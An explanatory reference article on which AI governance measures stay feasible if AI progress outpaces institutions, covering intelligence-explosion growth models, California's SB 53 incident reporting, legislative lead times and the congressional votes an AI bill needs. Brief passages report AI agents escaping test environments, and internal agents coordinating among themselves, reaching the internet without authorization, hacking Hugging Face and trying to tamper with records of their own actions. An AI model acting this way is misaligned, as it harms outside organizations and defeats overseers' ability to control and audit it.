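# Which AI governance options remain feasible if capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt

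## What does it mean for AI to outpace institutions?

AI governance is the set of laws, agency rules, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how AI is developed and used. It depends on institutions, the lasting bodies or sets of rules through which people decide together, such as legislatures, agencies, courts, treaties and company boards. AI outpaces institutions when AI systems change faster than institutions can understand the change, agree on a response and carry it out.

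AI already outpaces institutions to some degree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, and a threshold based only on training does not account for that gain.

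Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, raises the problem most sharply. It includes systems that a company uses only internally. These systems now do a growing share of the work (ideas, code, experiments) that produces better AI, a trend known as the automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026, AI systems there carried out 1% of research and development work on their own, with people supervising only at a high level; by August the figure was 26%. In November, the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and judged that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).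 METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

If this process feeds on itself, it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. Developers can use improved software in their research almost immediately, so the loop need not wait for new chip factories. Chan and colleagues do not think it has started, because automation has not yet raised productivity enough. Estimates of whether it would start, and how fast progress would then be, rely on mathematics and limited data.

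### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates how such a speed-up would affect human decisions by compressing the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear missiles, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, the course taken "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks."

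The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people still need as long as before to think, talk and learn. If thought, conversation and elections also ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner and the speed-up would do no harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the experiment, which illustrates the danger better. Technology keeps its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People have as much to decide as before, with roughly a tenth of the hours in which to learn the facts, argue and change their minds.

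Institutions add their own delays to those of the human brain. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines, held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, even though officials were trying to hurry in the middle of a pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The rule is sensible at ordinary speed, but if technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change during that month as changes in ten months now.

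AI could speed up the response as well as the threat, and in some fields it probably would. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense in computer security to move at similar speeds, since both are largely digital. Defense is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Chan and colleagues also allow that the pressure on institutions might be milder than feared, because AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they do so generally, and experiments and supply chains would still take time.

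MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with faster progress, not that faster progress would be worse overall than progress at the ordinary pace. Their argument does not depend on progress being exactly ten times faster, because any lasting gap between the speed of progress and the speed of decision-making leaves less time to deliberate on each decision.

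### Why some measures have to come early

Some hard questions need attention before AI is good enough to help answer them. A problem can arrive before the AI that could manage it, for example if a small group uses moderately capable systems to seize control of a country. Some remedies are also available only for a limited time, even if the problem comes later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some other work should wait. Searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, makes little sense if AI will soon search far better.

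The most obvious reason AI could outpace institutions is that institutions need time to prepare. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and even very advanced AI might not shorten that by much, because the parties are human. Officials also need time to learn the background to decisions they will later have to make quickly. Elections and changes in company leadership follow their own schedules, so the people in charge during the fastest change may well have taken office before it began.

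Precedents are another reason, though the evidence is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and that major agreements on the use of outer space are likely by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged, but for decades few states could do much in space. It is unclear whether a norm would survive the same amount of technological change in six years, or whether states would honor it once it went against their interests.

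Limits on AI also become harder to agree on as it becomes clearer who will gain most from it. While nobody can be sure, each party has a reason to accept limits on the eventual winner, but it loses that reason once it knows it has won. The same holds within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but the people who stand to gain such power will resist restrictions more as their prospects improve.

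None of this makes it wise to adopt every measure at once. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is in, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Faster progress worsens both risks because it leaves less time to gather evidence and act on it.

### What "feasible" means

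People use the word "feasible" of a policy in at least three senses, and a measure can pass in one and fail in another.

A measure is technically possible if somebody knows how to carry it out. A law requiring companies to use AI systems to reliably oversee other AI systems would not meet this condition, however many legislators supported it, because nobody yet knows how to make oversight by AI reliable.

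A measure is politically adoptable if the people whose consent it needs would give it. This can change quickly. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch" for their systems. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic later broke out of testing environments and attacked other organizations' computers, and the public became alarmed. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

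The remaining sense is effectiveness in time. A measure is effective in time only if its lead time is shorter than the time left before its deadline. Lead time is the time from deciding to pursue the measure until it works in practice. The deadline is the point after which the measure can no longer be adopted or no longer works.

An institution's deadline for adapting usually depends on how far AI has advanced, not on the calendar, so faster progress can make an institution late even if it works no slower than before. Suppose a treaty takes two years to set up and must be working before AI has made three more years of progress at today's pace. If the pace holds, the negotiators have a year to spare. If it doubles tomorrow, the deadline arrives in eighteen months and the treaty comes six months late.

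### Five questions for any measure

The test used throughout this reference is its own, and consists of five questions.

1. How long does the measure take to set up? The answer is its lead time, which includes the hiring, rule-writing and testing that follow a vote.
2. Who must agree? Each further government, chamber or company whose consent the measure needs can delay it or stop it.
3. When does the chance to adopt it expire? The answer is its deadline, stated where possible as a stage of AI development.
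4. Does it still work if AI advances faster than expected? Fixed thresholds and yearly reviews are the usual weak points.
5. Can people undo it if it was a mistake? A measure that they can easily reverse needs less evidence behind it.

A measure may still be worth adopting even if it does poorly on one question. For example, a treaty may be worth having because it is hard to undo.

### Incident reporting as a first case

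Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or was misused in a potentially harmful way. A California law, SB 53, makes it compulsory for frontier developers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

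The lead time was short by legislative standards. The bill dates from January 7, 2025, Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But in February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The office's first summary of incidents for the legislature and the governor is due from January 1, 2027, almost two years after the bill appeared.

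The law passed quickly partly because only one state's legislature and governor had to agree. Even so, it was a compromise, requiring transparency instead of the outside safety audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed.

A legislature could require incident reports at almost any stage at which companies still obey the law, but the reports are useful as a warning only if they start early enough. Companies use frontier systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated with no outsider able to see it. Reports that start after that would be too late.

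SB 53 does worst on the fourth question. It counts an incident as critical only if someone dies or is injured, if a catastrophic risk materializes, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold so that the law covers more incidents like the hackings of 2026.

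The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. On a plain reading, the law does not require developers to report incidents with those models, although it encourages them to. If progress were ten times faster, a 15-day reporting window would cover about five months of progress at today's pace.

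The drafters foresaw that the law would become outdated. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions (California Governor's Office, 2025). The required review covers which models and developers count as frontier. It does not have to cover what counts as an incident or how soon a developer must report one, and any update would still require the legislature to act.

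The 2026 hackings forced a quicker revision. In November a panel convened by Newsom proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour reporting window, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, it would still advance as much in 48 hours as it now does in nearly three weeks, but that is much better than five months.

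The measure would be easy to undo, because the legislature can amend or repeal the law and developers would have lost little beyond the staff time spent on compliance. A leaked report is harder to take back, which is presumably why the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act.

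## How fast could AI capabilities grow?

How much time institutions have to adapt depends on what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Progress could continue at about today's pace, speed up and then level off, or keep accelerating. Economists and AI researchers study this with models of how research effort turns into new ideas. Most of these models hold computing power, or compute, roughly fixed to test whether better software (algorithms, data, code and training methods) could sustain an acceleration on its own.

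### The feedback loop

In the feedback loop, many copies of an AI system look for ways to improve AI, and each improvement enlarges the company's effective research workforce for the next round. The size of this workforce is the number of human researchers who would produce as much. Some improvements let the system run on less computing power, so the same chips support more copies. Others let the company train a more capable system, whose copies each do better work.

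AI systems could form a very large research workforce from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's day of work. That is enough to match 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

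However, improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, illustrated the effect in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results make it twice as efficient to run, so there are now two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes six papers, they need three months and the pace stays the same, and if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down.

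### The growth equation and r

The standard equation for this process comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the effective research workforce. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a bigger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

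Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to software quality. Replacing E with A makes the percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality adds more research effort than the next doubling needs, so the next one comes sooner. If r is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

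Davidson points out that even if the value is below 1, progress could run ten times faster for a while, because automation would add a huge workforce before diminishing returns slowed progress.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software quality in three subfields of AI. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, the only one of the three intervals that lies wholly above 1. The estimate for computer vision is about 1.3, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

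The data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses work that spills over from other fields. For example, residual connections, a design feature of language models, drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume it grew at a constant rate. They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as they suggest, r is just under 1.

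Chan and colleagues discuss why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some apparent software gains may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low. The estimates also measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them.

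Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, addresses that last mismatch. He relies mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and estimates a value of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists an older estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

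### A tenfold speed-up, worked through

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the estimates of Ho and Whitfill were right and nothing else slowed it. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the present doubling time for training efficiency.

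| Months after full automation | Doublings so far | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2.9 times |
| 15.1 | 6 | 5.1 times |
| 17.2 | 9 | 11.4 times |

The pace of progress passes ten times its starting level after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months, software advances by only about 17 months' worth of progress at the starting pace. If the equation continued to hold, there would be infinitely many doublings before month 19. That is impossible, so the equation must become inaccurate at some point, but no one knows how far before or after the tenfold mark that would happen.

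The result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would more than double the speed of research, but most models, including Tadepalli's, cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years instead of one and a half, which is a modest difference for a treaty negotiation. If the true r were 0.9, the difference would be far larger because the acceleration would not be sustained.

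### What could slow the loop

The value of r already allows for diminishing returns, but not for a shortage of anything other than research labor.

Compute for experiments is probably the most serious constraint. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This would matter less if they could replace some experiments with more thought, for instance by designing tests better or stopping failing ones early.

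*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far labor can make up for scarce compute, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so the paper examines how far the companies shifted spending from researchers to compute. It reports the result as an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute and zero means that it cannot do so at all.

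In their first model, Whitfill and Wu treat all research compute alike and estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave a software-only explosion possible. In their second, they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, and estimate −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second estimate is right, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

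The two models use the same 27 yearly observations, so their disagreement comes from the assumption about experiments. The data also depend on a questionable assumption by Whitfill and Wu that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

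Researchers also disagree about whether small experiments are enough to develop better algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute. A commenter replied that three of them, including the transformer design behind modern language models, first appeared in experiments about ten million times smaller than a current frontier training run. Both could be right, since an idea can begin in a small experiment and still need large ones before anyone trusts it.

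Compute could also limit progress without blocking it. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. That cuts r to a third of its value and puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses another assumption, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Even with that limit, legislatures would face decades of software progress in a single year.

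Data may run short in some fields and not in others. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. The same method suits AI research, because an AI agent can change code and quickly measure the effect. But biology research often requires slow and costly experiments with real cells or patients. An explosion could therefore produce systems far better at programming and AI research than at most other work.

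Some research tasks may also resist automation. The basic equation assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli replaces this with a model in which AI takes over research task by task. In this model, an explosion requires two things to happen fast enough. AI must become able to do the remaining human tasks, or people will slow down the rest of the research. It must also come to need less compute to run, or the company will spread the same chips over more and more tasks without gaining any labor.

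To estimate the first of these, Tadepalli uses METR's data on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes in half of its attempts. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on running AI more efficiently are the 1.07 given earlier, so he thinks efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

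Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments. Its most useful result may be how much the outcome depends on the pace of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

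AI might also speed up progress for a while and then run out of things to improve, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Chan and colleagues think that no explosion has started, based on a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who also think that the loop is getting stronger.

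### The time each round takes

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, no matter how skilled the researchers are. Davidson argues that fast progress would itself reduce this delay. A company that made training 10,000 times more efficient could train for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of about 3,300 times. It could also improve an existing model through further training or better tools.

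In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows why such delays matter so much. The standard equation reaches infinity on a particular date because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain fed back into research at once. Real improvements arrive in steps, and Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, so progress cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however large each step is.

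Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. In the scenario he considers more plausible, growth begins at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and each generation takes less time. When generation times cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher but constant percentage rate. Eventually it levels off as the systems approach some limit.

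The higher constant rate could still be extreme. If each round took two weeks and doubled software quality, progress would be about ten times as fast as the current doubling every four and a half months. Ord similarly notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year. For institutions, how high the rate of progress climbs before it levels off matters more than whether growth is technically explosive.

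His analysis also implies that finding returns above or below 1 over a short period is only weak evidence about what comes next, because an explosion depends on how returns behave over the whole course of progress. Near 1, small measurement errors would lead to opposite forecasts.

### The case that society has longer

All of these models concern invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption matters more. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. They think the last step sets the pace of AI's effects on society and will take decades. One of their precedents is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their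 buildings and reorganized work, decades later. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Slow adoption could even hold back invention, because companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips. Local opposition has a similar effect: at least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026. However, invention depends less on adoption when investors finance much of the companies' spending before the revenue arrives, as they do now.

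The argument is strongest for effects that depend on millions of separate decisions, such as reorganizing hospitals or replacing office workers. Governments may have years to adapt to those even if AI capabilities grow quickly. The argument is much weaker for dangers that need only one adopter. The feedback loop is one of these, because it can run inside a single company that has a strong incentive to use its own best systems immediately.

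Loss of control can also occur before an AI system has any customers. Chan and colleagues describe one of the 2026 hackings, in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of computer-security tests, each to be completed in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorization, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. A state could likewise use a lead in AI for cyberattacks before its economy adopts the technology, and rivals who feared this might act first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could try to take power in its own country.

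Institutions can therefore largely match the pace of their rules for AI in schools or hospitals to the pace of adoption, but their rules for what happens inside AI companies have to keep up with capabilities.

### Three speeds

The following sections compare measures at three speeds of capability growth. The boundaries are rough, and "today" means late 2026. The last column shows how many years of progress, at today's pace, AI would make during two years of treaty negotiations.

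| Speed | What happens | Progress in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | AI's help roughly offsets the growing difficulty of research, and capabilities keep growing at about today's pace. | 2 years |
| Fast | Progress rises to about three times today's pace and then levels off because compute, data or human tasks hold it back. | Up to 6 years |
| Explosive | Progress keeps accelerating and passes ten times today's pace within about two years of full automation. | About 9 years or more |

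The fast case matches a strict version of the bottleneck view, which holds that no amount of AI labor could speed up progress more than two- or threefold. Davidson attributes this view to some economists. The explosive figure follows the worked example and assumes that progress stops accelerating once it is ten times as fast. If negotiations began only after progress reached that pace, 20 years of progress would occur in the same two years.

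Fast and explosive growth would be hard to tell apart at first. In the worked example, the explosive case reaches about three times the starting pace of progress after a year, which is also the pace at which the fast case levels off. If growth were explosive, a government that waited that year to see which case it faced would have about five months before the pace reached ten times its starting level.

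## Why do institutions change slowly?

Five months is far less than governments usually need for a major law, rule or treaty. The table gives some lead times and the events they are measured between. The figures for US federal rules come from two reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The 2009 review covered 16 rules from several agencies, and the 2012 review covered the standards that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued between 1981 and 2010.

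| Measure | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | Original date of application, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| US federal rules | Agency begins work | Final rule | About 4 years on average (1 to almost 14) |
| OSHA safety standards | Agency begins work | Final standard | Over 7 years on average (15 months to 19 years) |
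| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons | Presidents agree to negotiate, April 2009 | Entry into force, February 2011 | 1 year 10 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group forms in Geneva, 1980 | Entry into force, April 1997 | 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Negotiations begin, January 1994 | Not yet in force | Almost 33 years so far |
| 22nd Amendment to the US Constitution (two-term limit for presidents) | Congress proposes it, March 1947 | Ratification, February 1951 | 3 years 11 months |
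| 26th Amendment (voting age of 18) | Congress proposes it, March 1971 | Ratification, July 1971 | 100 days |

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, was out of date before it passed. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the Act, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, 6 years and 7 months after the original proposal, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Even on the original schedule, AI progressing three times as fast as today would have made almost 16 years' worth of progress at today's pace between the proposal and the date those rules applied.

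Both constitutional amendments needed approval from two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but one took 14 times as long as the other. How long a change takes depends on how many people have to approve it and how much they disagree.

### Who has to agree

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares political systems by their veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. A new law needs parliament's approval in Greece, while in the United States it needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a presidential veto.

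Each veto player accepts only changes that it prefers to current policy, so adding one can narrow the range of possible changes but never widen it. Suppose that the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and current law stands at 2. The Senate's ideal is 6 and the House's is 8, and each accepts anything closer to its ideal than current law is. The two chambers could agree on any stricter law below 10. A president whose ideal is 3 would accept nothing above 4, and a president whose ideal is 1 would accept no tightening at all. Adding a veto player whose ideal is 7 would not narrow the range, because it would accept everything that both chambers accept.

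The European single market shows the effect of removing vetoes. Until 1987, the member governments normally decided by unanimity, so each could veto a proposal. They then agreed to decide many matters by a large majority. Hundreds of laws followed, and according to Tsebelis the governments completed the single market within five years.

### The votes for an AI law in Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats, and two Louisiana races go to runoffs on December 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that they will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes,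 because a minority can otherwise block a final vote with a filibuster.

The next table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

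If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30. The Senate is harder, because they would need 11 of its 44 Republicans, or a quarter. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Overrides of Presidential Vetoes* explains that a president needs only one vote more than a third of either chamber to sustain a veto. Trump could therefore lose ten Republican senators and still block the bill.

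Congress rarely overrides a presidential veto. By June 2015, it had overridden 110 of the 1,500 vetoes in which the president returned the bill, or 7.3%, though the many vetoes before 1961 lower that figure (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Even a large majority can fall short. In March 2015 the Senate voted 62 to 37 to override President Obama's veto of a Keystone oil pipeline bill (WGBH, *Failed Keystone Veto Override Marks Another Win for Veto Pen*, 2015), but with 99 senators voting, supporters needed 66 votes.

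Trump said on November 20 that he would veto the Democrats' bills, but he also presented the threat as a reason to bargain with him, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026). He mentioned health care as a possible area of agreement. Agreement on AI looks less likely because his administration has opposed binding safety requirements.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because the issue divides the parties less than most. A recent bill to speed up construction permits shows that such coalitions can form. It passed the Senate by 62 to 33, with votes from 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and an independent, according to Lidovky.cz's *Přijde záplava datacenter?*. But a bill can fail even when both parties share its aim. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing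 energy costs* reports that in September 2026 Senate Democrats blocked a bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centers, which they thought was too weak.

Democrats may not vote as a bloc. They disagree about licensing, liability and taxes for AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. An Associated Press report on WPXI's website found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include or whether federal rules should replace state ones.

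Some routes require fewer actors to agree. A majority in either chamber can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent. Legislators can also attach AI provisions to bills that a president would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin expects measures with wide support, such as stricter controls on chip exports to China, to do better than a strong general safety law. He doubts such a law could win a two-thirds majority today without losing most of its force.

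Ending the filibuster would not solve this. It would let 51 senators pass a bill, but overriding a veto would still take 67.

### Past choices and limited attention

A policy can be hard to change even if few people would choose it again. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) attributes this to increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes continuing more attractive than switching.

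He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds. But once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final mix therefore depends mostly on the early draws, which are largely luck.

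Laws can also become entrenched as people adapt to them. Companies hire staff and build systems to comply, agencies develop procedures, and the people who benefit organize to defend the law. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this because formal institutions resist change and those in power can use their authority to gain more power. State AI laws may be an early example. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring transparency from frontier developers, and each new law gives companies and officials another reason to keep that approach. Entrenchment helps well-designed laws last, but it also makes bad ones harder to replace.

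Legislators can deal with only a few issues at a time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argue that this produces long periods of stability broken by sudden shifts. Most of the time, a legislature leaves an issue to a small circle of committee members, officials and companies with similar views, who make minor adjustments. When a crisis or a new argument draws wider attention, outsiders get involved, their involvement attracts more people, and the original circle loses control of the issue.

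In the 1950s, a small group of legislators, officials and companies promoted American nuclear power with little opposition. Critics later took their objections to courts, regulators and state governments, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

On this account, an average lead time can be misleading, because a measure may go nowhere for years and then pass in weeks. Public alarm at the AI hackings of 2026 has already swayed some politicians, including California's governor. Wiblin guesses that winning over Trump, or two-thirds of Congress, would take another event at least as shocking. If so, the timing of any law would depend on chance, and the event might come too late for the law to be useful.

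### Expertise, lobbying and rivals

Officials need to understand an AI system before they can write rules for it or check that its developer complies. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI policy, told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the consequences of rapid change (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Even an expert agency would depend on companies for much of the information it needs, such as which models they are training and how much compute they are using. An agency that has to hire specialists and then negotiate for information is late to start writing and enforcing rules.

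Lobbying slows institutions because blocking a change is easier than making one. Opponents of a bill have to win over only one of the people or bodies that can veto it, while its supporters have to win over all of them. The economist Mancur Olson also pointed out that a few companies with a lot to lose can organize more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little.

In 2023, the Democratic-led Senate held nine closed meetings on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg describe technology executives' access at these meetings as extraordinary. Bills on deceptive election content, high-risk systems and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also contributed, because the press and the public learned little about the proposals. The failures alone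 cannot show which explanation matters more.

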